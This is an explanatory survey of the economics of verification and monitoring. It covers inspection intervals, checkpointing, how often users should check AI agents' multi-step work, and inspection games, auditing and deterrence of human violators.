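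The theorem seems to conflict with the exponential detection law, under which the first moment of checking is the most productive. They differ in what a short check can reveal. Under the detection law, a glance at a report is unlikely to find the error, but finding it proves the report wrong. Chade and Schlee give an example in which such rare but conclusive evidence has positive value from the start. A small amount of information can also be valuable to someone undecided between releasing a draft and discarding it. If 10% of drafts were wrong, both choices would lose 60 minutes, so any warning more likely on a wrong draft than on a correct one would be worth having.

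Later work has tried to establish how general the result is. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) gives a condition that depends only on how fast the evidence becomes informative, starting from no information. The first bit of information has no marginal value for any decision if that speed is zero at the start, but has some for at least one decision if the speed is above zero. Chade and Schlee consider their sufficient conditions restrictive, but doubt that any broad model can rule out increasing returns to information.

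Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, reaches a more favourable result by letting the decision-maker choose the most useful evidence of any given amount. Each further bit of evidence is then worth no more than the one before, and the first bit always has value. If someone instead chose the least useful evidence, a little of it would almost always be worthless. The proof averages different kinds of evidence, and a supervisor can do something similar by reading only some drafts. Reading every draft for one minute is worth nothing, but reading one draft in ten for ten minutes takes the same time and is worth 1.62 minutes per draft on average. Since each full reading is worth more than the time it takes, the supervisor should read every draft in full.

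### Comparing total costs

The supervisor can handle all of these cases by comparing total costs. The options to compare are checking nothing, checking everything, any amount in between at which marginal benefit is falling and equals marginal cost, and any point where marginal benefit drops suddenly, such as the end of a file. The supervisor works out the total expected cost of each option, including any preparation, and chooses the lowest.

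Suppose 3% of reports contain an error, and the analyst's searches follow the exponential law with κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes. The first-order condition gives a reading time of 6.3 minutes and an expected cost of 11.6 minutes, against 18 for signing unread. But if the analyst must first spend ten minutes opening the source files, the expected cost of checking rises to 21.6 minutes, and signing unread is better. Opening the files takes ten minutes however long the analyst then reads, so it doesn't change the first-order condition, and 6.3 minutes is still the optimal reading time once the files are open.

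With the preparation included, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 3.8%, compared with 0.85% without it. At the 3.8% threshold, the best reading time jumps from zero to about seven and a half minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* finds similarly abrupt switches between verifying an AI system's work and accepting it unverified.

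## How often to check during a long task

The checks discussed so far all come at the end of a piece of work. But a payment program that runs all year, or an AI agent that takes two hundred steps to build a report, can go wrong long before anyone looks, and the damage grows until someone does. For long tasks like these, the supervisor has to decide how often to check as well as how carefully.

### Errors that stay hidden until the next check

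Suppose the invoice office uses a program to pay routine bills. Occasionally the program picks up a wrong setting, such as an expired discount, and loses money until someone notices. Let k be the cost of checking the settings, λ the average number of faults per day, and h the loss per day while a fault lasts.

If the office checks every T days, checking costs k/T per day. A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 days on average. The total cost per day is

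k/T + λhT/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

−k/T² + λh/2 = 0, or T* = √(2k/(λh)).

If a check costs $50, a fault occurs every 100 days on average, and each fault loses $400 a day, the office should check every √(100/4) = 5 days. Checking then costs $10 a day and faults cost another $10. The two amounts are always equal at the best interval. The office also has to pay to correct each fault however often it checks, so the repair cost doesn't affect the interval.

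Because of the square root, cutting the fault rate to a quarter only doubles the best interval and only halves the daily loss from faults, from $10 to $5. A more reliable program therefore reduces the damage, whereas under the exponential detection law a better worker left the number of escaped errors unchanged.

The formula assumes that faults are rare and arrive at a steady rate. *Optimum checking procedures* (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963) covers the more general case of a system that can have any distribution of lifetimes and whose failure is revealed only by inspection. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* notes that the exact schedule is hard to compute because it requires trying one first inspection time after another. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) simplifies the problem by treating checks as so frequent that they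 form a continuous stream. When the loss is proportional to the time a fault stays hidden, this amounts to applying the square-root rule at each moment, so a machine whose failure rate quadruples as it wears out needs checks twice as often.

Checks can also miss a fault. If each check independently has a probability s of catching a fault, the fault survives (1 − s)/s checks on average and lasts an average of T/2 + T(1 − s)/s days. With a catch rate of 70%, the office should check every 3.7 days instead of every 5, and its total cost rises from $20 a day to about $27. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for any distribution of failures and for checks that take time.

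### Saving work before a crash

The same square root appears in computing. A long-running program saves its state at regular checkpoints so that it doesn't have to start over after a crash. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out how far apart the checkpoints should be. If a save takes C hours and the program saves every T hours, it spends a fraction C/T of its time saving. If it crashes every M hours on average, and each crash destroys half an interval of work on average, it wastes a further fraction T/(2M) of its time. The total loss is smallest when T = √(2CM). With a six-minute save and a crash every 20 hours on average, the program should save every two hours, and it loses about 10% of its time to saving and repeated work.

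A crash loses half an interval of work on average, however crashes are spread over time, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013). Daly (2006) refined Young's formula to include the restart time R. *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016) gives one of his results as √(2C(M + R)) − C, and calls it an excellent estimate when the interval and the save together take less than half of M. With a half-hour restart, this formula changes the best interval in the example only from 2 hours to 1.9.

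A crash is obvious immediately, but other errors may corrupt the work for a long time before anyone detects them. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, conclude that when detection is very slow, the best checkpoint interval is at least as long as the detection delay. But *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula remains a good approximation whatever the delay, provided that errors are rare enough.

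The disagreement probably comes from how many saved copies the program keeps. If it keeps only the latest, a save made after the error overwrites the last good copy, so the interval between saves has to be longer than the delay in detecting the error. If it keeps older copies, it can return to a good one, and slow detection adds the same loss to each error however often the program saves.

### Redoing a whole segment

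An AI agent that enters a wrong date usually carries on, and every later step that relies on the date is wrong too. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and one wrong step spoils everything after it. A check after every n steps takes as much work as k steps and shows whether those n steps contain an error, but not where. If they do, the agent redoes all n steps.

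Each attempt at a segment costs n + k steps and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the agent needs (1 − ε)⁻ⁿ attempts on average. Dividing by n gives the cost per step of finished work:

(1 + k/n)·(1 − ε)⁻ⁿ ≈ 1 + k/n + εn.

The approximation holds when both k/n and εn are small. Its overhead, k/n + εn, is lowest at

n* = √(k/ε),

where it equals 2√(kε). Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive both the exact cost and this rule. They explain that Young's formula has an extra factor of 2 under the root because a crash destroys half a segment on average, whereas here the agent repeats the whole segment.

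If a check takes as much work as 4 steps and 1% of steps go wrong, the rule gives a check every √(4/0.01) = 20 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checking | Cost of redoing work | Approximate overhead | Exact overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 1% | 401% | 405% |
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 85% | 89% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 47% |
| 40 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 64% |
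| 200 | 2% | 200% | 202% | 661% |

Overhead rises slowly as the spacing between checks moves away from the best value. Doubling or halving the spacing given by the rule raises the approximate overhead only from 40% to 50%, and a spacing r times the best one multiplies the overhead by (r + 1/r)/2. The same holds for the payment program, where checking every 2.5 or every 10 days costs $25 a day instead of $20. A supervisor can therefore choose a reasonable spacing from a rough estimate of the error rate, since an estimate four times too high only halves the spacing.

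The exact figures are worse for long segments, because a long segment may fail several times before it succeeds. Checking every 10 steps takes less total work than checking every 40, so a supervisor who is unsure should err toward checking more often. For a 200-step task, checking only at the end is even worse than checking after every step.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. The model carried a number through 16 steps of arithmetic, each time multiplying, adding and keeping the last 16 digits. It got about 4.9% of steps wrong. A program checked the work in segments, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. The formula predicted that, of the spacings tested, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would require the least total work, and the measurements agreed. When a check counted as 16 steps, the predicted totals for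 spacings of 8 and 16 steps were within 1% of each other, so the agreement there is weak evidence. When a check counted as one step and was done every four steps, the formula predicted a total of 24.4 steps of work, and the measured average was 24.2.

These tests had a reliable checker and a right answer at every step, but the error rate still varied sharply from one point in the arithmetic to another. Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected cost still lies between the formula's values for the lowest and highest error rates, provided the rates stay within that range when the agent tries again. An agent that misreads an instruction may break that condition by repeating the same mistake on every attempt. Redoing the segment then won't help until someone explains what went wrong.

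### Checks whose cost grows with the segment

The square-root rule depends on each check having a fixed cost. Suppose instead that a reviewer must read every step, and reading a step costs a fraction v of doing it. A check of n steps then costs vn, and the cost per finished step is

(1 + v)·(1 − ε)⁻ⁿ.

This rises with n, so it is best to check after every step. Checking less often doesn't reduce the reading, because the reviewer eventually has to read every step, and it leaves more work to redo after an error. At v = 0.2 and ε = 1%, checking every 20 steps adds 47% overhead, the same as before, but checking every step adds only 21%.

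Most checks have a fixed part and a part that grows with the length of the segment. Opening the files takes the same time for any segment, while reading takes longer for a longer one. If the fixed part takes *a* steps and reading takes *v* per step, the rule still applies with *a*/(1 + *v*) in place of *k*. With *a* = 2 and *v* = 0.1, checking 20 steps of work again takes 4 steps, but the best spacing is now about 13 steps.

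An interface that lets a reviewer resume quickly should lead to more frequent checks. One that only speeds up reading slightly lengthens the best interval between checks.

### When people should check an AI agent

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) based a schedule of checks on how people supervise agents in practice. They first watched eight people use commercial AI agents for five tasks, including booking travel, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of the agents they reviewed ran a task to the end without asking for confirmation, and seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

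The participants usually went through four stages. In the *confirmation* stage, they compared the result with what they had asked for. If the result looked wrong, they moved to *diagnosis*, reading the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error. In *correction*, they told the agent how to fix that step, and in the *redo* stage, the agent repeated the work from there. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 included diagnosis, and 33 included correction.

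Diagnosis takes time, but it saves the steps before the error. On average the user reads half the segment and the agent redoes half. The best spacing is then roughly

√(2k/(εh)),

where k is the time to confirm a result and h is the time to read one step plus the time to redo one. This is the rule for the payment program, with steps in place of days. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues set 10 seconds for a confirmation, 3 for reading a step and 10 for redoing it. With an error rate of 9% per step, the formula gives a check about every 4 steps, and with 1% about every 12. Their own program, applied to a 16-step task, found that a single check at the end was best when the error rate was 1%.

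The formula assumes that all steps are alike. For steps that differ, Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming, a method that solves the end of a problem first and works backwards. Let V(i) be the lowest expected time still needed once the user knows that the first i steps are right. With d for the time to read a step and r for the time to redo one, V(i) is the smallest value, over every possible next checkpoint j, of

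k + P(steps i+1 to j are right)·V(j) + Σ P(first error is at m)·[(m − i)·d + (j − m + 1)·r + V(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j. If all of these steps are right, the task continues from step j. If step m is the first error, the user reads up to m, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the schedule resumes from the last correct step, m − 1. The formula leaves out the time to explain each correction because the user must explain every error no matter when the check takes place.

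Their worked example has five steps, with success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, reading a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The solution to the equation is to check after steps 2 and 5 if nothing goes wrong. This schedule takes an expected 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check covers the two least reliable steps. If it shows that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the best next check is after step 3.

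#### The study of 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared this kind of schedule with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants supervised a simulated agent in three tasks: shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). They did each task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with only a final check. The two versions of a task had different content, but the error came at the same point in both. To schedule the intermediate checks, the researchers assumed that each step succeeded 87.5%, 91% or 93% of the time, depending on the task.

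Intermediate checks reduced average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Most of it came from tasks with early errors, where the checks reduced the time by about 29%. They reduced it by about 2% when the error came in the middle, and increased it by about 4.5% when the error came late.

Intermediate checks meant more confirmations, but each one took 38% less time on average because the user had fewer steps to consider. Longer segments evidently take longer to confirm, which favours shorter segments than a fixed confirmation time would. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference.

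The time saving probably overstates what a user would gain on an average run. The comparison covers 144 pairs of trials, three per participant, so it seems to leave out the one error-free trial each participant also did. At the success rates assumed in the schedules, about a third of runs would contain no error, and an intermediate check on those runs would only take up time. A more reliable agent would finish more runs without errors and need fewer checks.

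The experiment also did not compare the schedule with other ways of placing intermediate checks. Zhou and colleagues made that comparison only in simulation, using random schedules in which each step had a fixed probability of being a checkpoint. They averaged 5,000 runs for each probability. Tasks took longer with very few or very many checks. Their schedule did only slightly better than the best random ones, so most of the gain seems to come from the number of checks. Exact placement should matter more when reliability varies. In another simulation, where four steps in the middle of a task were error-prone, the schedule had extra checks in that part.

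Simulated agents let the researchers set when and where each error occurred, but they left out much of what makes supervision difficult. The model requires results to be clearly right or wrong, and it treats every step the user approved as correct. In the first study, some participants could not decide whether an agent had made a mistake by booking a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In three Overcooked trials, participants noticed that the result was wrong but failed to find the first error.

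The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. But an agent can't unsend an email and may be unable to recover a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. If an action can't be undone, the check has to come before it, even if the regular schedule would place the check several steps later.

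## Monitoring people or agents who respond to being monitored

An AI agent that misreads a date will usually do so whether or not a check is due, but a supplier's decision to skip a required safety test depends on how likely the buyer is to find out. The supplier's violation rate therefore depends on the level of monitoring, so the buyer can't measure that rate once and treat it as fixed.

### Deterrence and the marginal benefit

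Let p be the share of deliveries that the buyer inspects, k the cost of an inspection, and c the loss when the buyer accepts an untested delivery. Suppose that an inspection always shows whether the supplier did the test, and that sending a delivery back costs nothing. If suppliers skip the test on a share q(p) of deliveries when the inspection rate is p, the expected cost per delivery is

p·k + (1 − p)·q(p)·c.

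Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

q(p)·c + (1 − p)·(−q′(p))·c = k.

The first term on the left is the loss that one more inspection avoids by catching a violation. The second term is the deterrent effect, which is positive because q falls as p rises, so fewer violations occur among uninspected deliveries.

Suppose an inspection costs $50 and an untested delivery costs the buyer $1,000 on average. The buyer receives 10,000 deliveries and inspects 10% of them, and 4% of all deliveries are untested. Raising the inspection rate to 11% would lower the untested share to 3.8%. The extra 100 inspections cost $5,000 and catch about four untested deliveries, which saves $4,000. They also prevent about 18 untested deliveries among the 8,900 that remain uninspected, which saves another $18,000. The total saving of $22,000 is more than four times the cost of the extra inspections,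 but a buyer who counted only the untested deliveries caught would reject them.

The second term depends on what suppliers believe. If the buyer raises the inspection rate without telling anyone, the extra inspections deter nobody until suppliers notice.

### Fines in place of inspections

A supervisor can also deter violations by punishing them. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. In his model, people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the expected punishment, so a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as much as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine.

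With 10,000 deliveries and $50 inspections, inspecting 10% costs $50,000 and inspecting 1% costs $5,000. The larger fine costs society almost nothing, because it only moves money from the offender to someone else. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy sets the probability of conviction close to zero and the fine very high. The case for this policy is even stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a ruinous fine then deters them more than a large chance of a modest one.

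Becker did not think real enforcement should rely on rare but severe punishment. Evidence from American felonies suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his model, this means that they like risk at the margin, so a society should keep the chance of conviction well above zero. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. And an offender can't pay a fine larger than his wealth, so heavy punishment often means prison, which costs the public money as well as hurting the offender.

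Stigler objected to very heavy penalties for a different reason. An offender decides how serious an offence to commit as well as whether to commit one. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. Stigler called the extra deterrent against the larger offence *marginal deterrence*. Suppose a supplier faces a $5,000 fine for skipping any number of tests, and the buyer detects one offender in fifty. The expected fine is $100 whether the supplier skips one $150 test or ten of them, so a supplier who skips one will skip all ten. The expected penalty has to grow with the gain to discourage the larger violation, so the buyer can't impose the maximum fine on every offender.

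Mistaken convictions also weaken deterrence, because they shrink the difference between the expected fines for violating and for complying. If the buyer fines 10% of violators and, by mistake, 1% of honest suppliers, and the fine is $1,000, violating raises a supplier's expected fine by only $90, from $10 to $100. Stigler counted the costs of defending innocent people among the costs of enforcement.

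### The inspection game

Becker and Stigler treated the chance of detection as something the authority chooses in advance. An inspector may instead decide case by case whether to inspect, and inspecting is less worthwhile when violations are rarer. The *inspection game* describes this situation. Suppose the supplier gains $100 by skipping the test if the buyer doesn't inspect, but loses $400 if the buyer does. The buyer's costs are the same as before.

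| | Buyer inspects | Buyer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier skips the test | Supplier −$400, buyer −$50 | Supplier +$100, buyer −$1,000 |
| Supplier does the test | Supplier $0, buyer −$50 | Supplier $0, buyer $0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the buyer always inspects, suppliers do the test, and the buyer then has no reason to inspect. If the buyer stops inspecting, suppliers skip the test, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing.

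Suppliers are indifferent between testing and skipping when

(1 − p)·100 = p·400, or p = 20%.

The buyer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when

q·1,000 = 50, or q = 5%.

The buyer therefore inspects 20% of deliveries, and 5% arrive untested. The condition for q is the break-even test, so the violation rate settles at the break-even error rate. The size of the fine doesn't appear in this condition and affects only how often the buyer has to inspect to keep suppliers indifferent.

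In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) concluded that a heavier penalty leaves the frequency of violations unchanged and reduces the frequency of enforcement. He called the opposite belief the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Unlike the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on whether people take umbrellas, the chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed. Tsebelis accepted that a higher fine may reduce speeding at first, but argued that the police then notice the drop and patrol less, until speeding returns to its old level. By the same reasoning, rewarding people for obeying the law doesn't reduce violations in equilibrium either.

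The next table shows how changing one number in the example changes the equilibrium. The last column shows what the buyer would pay if it could commit to inspecting just often enough to stop violations.

| Case | Share inspected | Share untested | Buyer's cost per delivery | Cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20% | 5% | $50 | $10 |
| Supplier loses $900 if caught | 10% | 5% | $50 | $5 |
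| Skipping the test gains $200 | 33% | 5% | $50 | $17 |
| Inspection costs $25 | 20% | 2.5% | $25 | $5 |
| Untested delivery costs $2,000 | 20% | 2.5% | $50 | $10 |

Changes in the supplier's payoffs affect only inspections, and changes in the buyer's payoffs affect only violations. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect. The effect suggests that a policymaker who wants fewer violations should make inspection cheaper or reward inspectors more for what they find. Without commitment, the buyer does no better than it would by inspecting everything, so its cost per delivery always equals the cost of an inspection.

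The equilibrium can hold without anyone choosing at random. For example, one supplier in twenty might always cheat while the rest never do. Tsebelis also showed that people can arrive at the same proportions by switching to whichever choice has been giving them better results.

#### Does punishment really have no effect?

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction in a laboratory in Leipzig. Their 196 participants first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in which half of them could steal from one another and the other half could pay to inspect. In each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some participants started with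 the lower fine and others with the higher one.

In theory, the higher fine should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. In the 5,880 decisions that Rauhut and Junker recorded, it reduced both, and it affected theft more than inspections. Inspections fell by less than predicted. Inspectors checked too little when the fine was low, and theft was above 50%, but they checked too much when the fine was high, and theft was below 50%. Thieves thus reacted sensibly to the inspectors, who did not fully anticipate the thieves' behavior.

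Fifteen rounds under each fine may have been too few for behaviour to settle, and Tsebelis expected a higher fine to deter people at first. But laws and budgets also change before behaviour reaches equilibrium, so a temporary effect can matter. Other critics questioned the model. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and concluded that severity may affect offending. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), which applies the game to tax evasion, calls the claim that penalties have no effect misleading because the payoffs are not independent of one another. For example, if a higher fine also pays for inspections, it changes the inspector's payoffs, and the violation rate falls.

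### Committing to an inspection rate

The last column of the table assumes that the buyer announces it will inspect slightly more than 20% of deliveries, chosen at random, and that suppliers believe the announcement. Skipping the test then loses money on average, so every supplier runs the test. The buyer's cost falls from $50 per delivery to about $10, all of it spent on inspections that find nothing. A higher fine is also valuable again, because it lets the buyer deter the same violation with fewer inspections. Becker's argument for replacing inspections with fines therefore works only if the authority can commit to its inspection rate.

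Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, describe this as inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and is committed to it. The commitment becomes unattractive as soon as it works, because when every supplier complies, each inspection costs $50 and avoids no immediate loss. The buyer would save $10 per delivery by quietly stopping, and if suppliers foresee this, they have no reason to believe the announcement.

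Judging inspectors by the violations they find makes the problem worse, because inspectors who deter every violation find none. A buyer could instead publish the inspection rate, choose deliveries by lottery, and give a separate inspection team a budget that it can spend only on inspections. The team would then keep inspecting even though, on any given day, the violations it expected to catch wouldn't justify the cost.

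In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012), committing to an inspection rate in advance isn't always in the enforcer's interest, and its value depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. If a large firm moves first and expects the authority to inspect more when it sees more violations, the firm may violate the rules less to avoid attracting attention. An authority that had already fixed its inspection rate would lose this advantage.

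#### Long relationships without commitment

*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models supervision over many years, using a donor who repeatedly decides whether to pay aid to the same recipient. The recipient's effort affects whether its programme meets the donor's conditions, and the programme's quality persists for some time. The donor can learn the current quality only by paying for an inspection. Because the donor can't commit to future inspections, it inspects only when it wants to know the current quality.

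The donor waits after every inspection before inspecting again, because it has just learned the programme's quality and another inspection would cost money without revealing anything new. If the result was good, the donor pays without checking, the recipient makes no effort, and trust gradually declines. Once trust has fallen far enough, the donor starts inspecting at random times. If the result was bad, payments stop. The relationship may then end, or the recipient may work hard until the donor trusts it enough to inspect again. Both outcomes are possible when trust is low, and Achim and Knoepfle find that communication from the recipient can help avoid an unnecessary breakdown.

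The US workplace safety agency waits at least two years before inspecting the same site again. This matches the predicted break between inspections, though an agency with few inspectors might adopt the same rule just to reach more sites.

Cheaper inspections can also do harm in this model. In the one-off inspection game, halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate. In the long relationship, however, cheaper inspections can tempt the donor to inspect so often that the relationship is worth less to the recipient. The recipient then has less reason to work to preserve it, and equilibria in which it makes an effort can disappear. If the donor could commit to a policy in advance, it could keep the recipient working by inspecting at a fixed rate forever, even though it would already know what each inspection would find.

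### Checking according to reports and results

The buyer in the inspection game knows nothing about a delivery before inspecting it. Supervisors often see a report or a result before they check, and can deter the same violation at lower cost by using that information to choose which cases to check.

#### Borrowers who claim they cannot pay

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed loans in which only the borrower sees how much a project earned, unless the lender pays to verify it. This problem is called *costly state verification*. Ignoring interest, suppose a lender provides $70 for a project whose revenue is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $200, and verifying the revenue costs $10. Without verification, the borrower would always claim to have earned nothing.

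Townsend's solution is an ordinary debt contract. The borrower either repays $100 or reports revenue below $100, and in the second case the lender verifies the report and takes all the revenue. A borrower who earned more than $100 gains nothing by reporting a smaller amount that is still above $100, because the repayment is fixed, and loses everything by reporting less than $100. The borrower can pay in full half of the time. In the other half, the lender receives an average of $50 and spends $10 on verification, so overall it nets an average of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($50 − $10) = $70 and breaks even. Verification costs an average of $5 per loan, instead of the $10 it would cost to verify every report.

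#### Random audits and rewards for honesty

Townsend's lender verifies every claim of low revenue. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that it is usually better to verify only a random sample of such claims. Suppose an insurer pays $100 for a reported loss and can fine a false claimant $50. If it checks a fraction *p* of claims, a false claimant gains 100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* dollars on average, which is zero when *p* is two-thirds. Checking the remaining third would add cost without deterring anyone else.

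Mookherjee and Png also found that the insurer should reward people whose claims turn out to be honest. Suppose it pays $80 on a claim it doesn't check and $112.50 on one it checks and finds true. A false claimant can gain at most $80, so checking 80/130, or about 62%, of claims is enough. Honest claimants still receive $100 on average. Paying $20 without a check and $300 after one would reduce the necessary share to 29%, but honest people with identical losses would then receive either $20 or $300, which defeats the purpose of insurance. The best policy balances the cost of checking against the risk it imposes on honest claimants.

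*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) finds a similar pattern when a supervisor decides what a worker must do but can't use money as a reward or penalty. With full commitment, the supervisor leaves efficient workers unchecked, excludes inefficient ones, and inspects those in between at random, rewarding the ones whose reports are verified as truthful.

#### Poor results as a trigger

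An employer can also use workers' results to decide whom to check. In *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, Ronald Dye (1986) considered an employer who sees a worker's output and can then pay to investigate how the worker behaved. He found that in many settings the best policy is to investigate whenever output falls below a critical level and never when it is above.

For example, suppose a careful salesperson has a bad month 10% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. If the firm investigates a random 20% of months, it catches a careless salesperson in 20% of months. If it investigates every bad month and no others, it catches a careless one in 50% of months. When everyone is careful, it investigates only 10% of months instead of 20%.

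In *Conditional Monitoring Policy Under Moral Hazard*, Kim and Suh (1992) let the employer choose how thoroughly to investigate, and found that spending on monitoring should fall as the observed outcome improves. Neither policy relies on chance, unlike the insurer's audits, probably because a claimant can choose what to report but a salesperson can't simply choose to have a good month. If workers could fake good results, the firm would have to check some of those too.

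A regulator can adjust how often it inspects each firm according to the firm's past compliance, as Winston Harrington showed in 1988 (recounted in Cason and Gangadharan 2006). A firm under frequent inspection may then comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine in that period, because a clean record returns it to the group that the regulator inspects less often. This is useful where the law limits the size of fines.

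#### When to stop watching

A supervisor must also decide when they have enough evidence. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) study an employer who wants a worker to make a certain effort and can observe a noisy measure of that effort for as long as doing so is worth the cost. The employer keeps a score, which is the total observed so far minus the total expected from a worker making the required effort. Under certain conditions on the worker's attitude to risk, the cheapest contract has two thresholds. The employer stops watching when the score reaches either threshold, and pays a bonus only if it reached the upper one.

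Suppose the thresholds are 3 points above zero and 1 point below, and chance alone moves the score by about 1 point in an hour. If the worker makes the required effort, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall. It has a 1/(1 + 3) = 25% chance of reaching the upper threshold first, and the employer watches for 1 × 3 = 3 hours on average. If the worker slackens enough to lower the score by an average of a quarter of a point per hour, the chance of a bonus falls to about 10%. The bonus has to be large enough for this difference to make the effort worthwhile.

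The result offers an explanation for contracts that pay a base wage and a single fixed bonus, which are common in banking and consulting. It depends on the employer being free to stop monitoring at any moment. An employer who always watched for three hours would see a range of scores, and the best contract would pay a different wage for each.

If workers don't mind risk much, the employer can come close to the ideal outcome by paying a very large bonus very rarely, which resembles Becker's rare but heavy fine. The employer must also commit to monitoring. In equilibrium, it already knows that the worker made the required effort, so it learns nothing by watching, but it must still watch to preserve the incentive.

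### Pay and monitoring

An employer can seldom fine a worker $10,000, but it can dismiss one, and dismissal is a heavier penalty when the job pays well. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz's 1984 paper *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* builds on this observation. In its model, a firm pays more than it needs to attract workers, so that they have something to lose if dismissed. If all firms do the same, wages rise above the market-clearing level and some people are left unemployed, so dismissed workers can't escape the penalty by moving straight to another firm.

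Suppose a worker can save effort worth $20 a day by slacking, and a firm checks on a share p of days and dismisses anyone it catches. The job pays m dollars a day more than the worker's alternative, after allowing for the effort, and would otherwise last another 200 days on average. Dismissal then costs the worker 200m, and working is worthwhile if

p × 200m ≥ 20, or m ≥ 0.1/p.

If a check costs $10, the firm's cost per worker per day is 10p + 0.1/p. This is lowest at p = √(0.1/10) = 10%, where the firm spends $1 a day on checks and $1 on extra pay. If a check cost $40, the firm would check on only 5% of days and pay an extra $2 a day. Pay and monitoring are substitutes here, since the firm can pay more and check less when checks are expensive.

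Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in their textbook *Economics, Organization and Management* (1992), describe jobs in which pay and monitoring rise together. When pay depends on measured performance, an error in the measurement makes the worker's income uncertain, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. In their model the compensation is

½ × r × β² × V,

where r measures the worker's dislike of risk, β is the share of measured output that the worker receives, and V is the variance of the measurement error. With r = 0.0001 per dollar and a typical error of $10,000 a year, the compensation is $50 when β is 10% and $800 when it is 40%. Better records that halve the variance would save $25 in the first case and $400 in the second. If the records cost $200 a year, only the firm with the stronger incentive should buy them. Once a firm has better records, it can also afford a larger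 β, because a given β now imposes less risk.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the firm wants a fixed amount of effort. A higher wage gives workers more to lose, so a smaller chance of detection is enough to secure that effort. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, by contrast, pay depends on the measurement, so every increase in the incentive makes accurate measurement more valuable.

### When monitoring reduces effort

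Each of these models assumes that people work only because of what they stand to gain or lose. If some work out of goodwill, monitoring may offend them and lead them to do less. In the marginal condition, −q′(p) would then be smaller than deterrence alone implies, or even negative.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their laboratory game, a worker starts with 120 points and decides how many to give to an employer, who receives twice that number. A selfish worker would give nothing. Before the worker decides, the employer can require a minimum or leave the choice free. In the version with a minimum of 10 points, workers gave an average of 23.0 points when the employer left them free and 17.5 when the employer imposed the minimum. The minimum prevented anyone from giving less than 10, but many workers who would have given more cut back, and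 employers lost overall. Many workers said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

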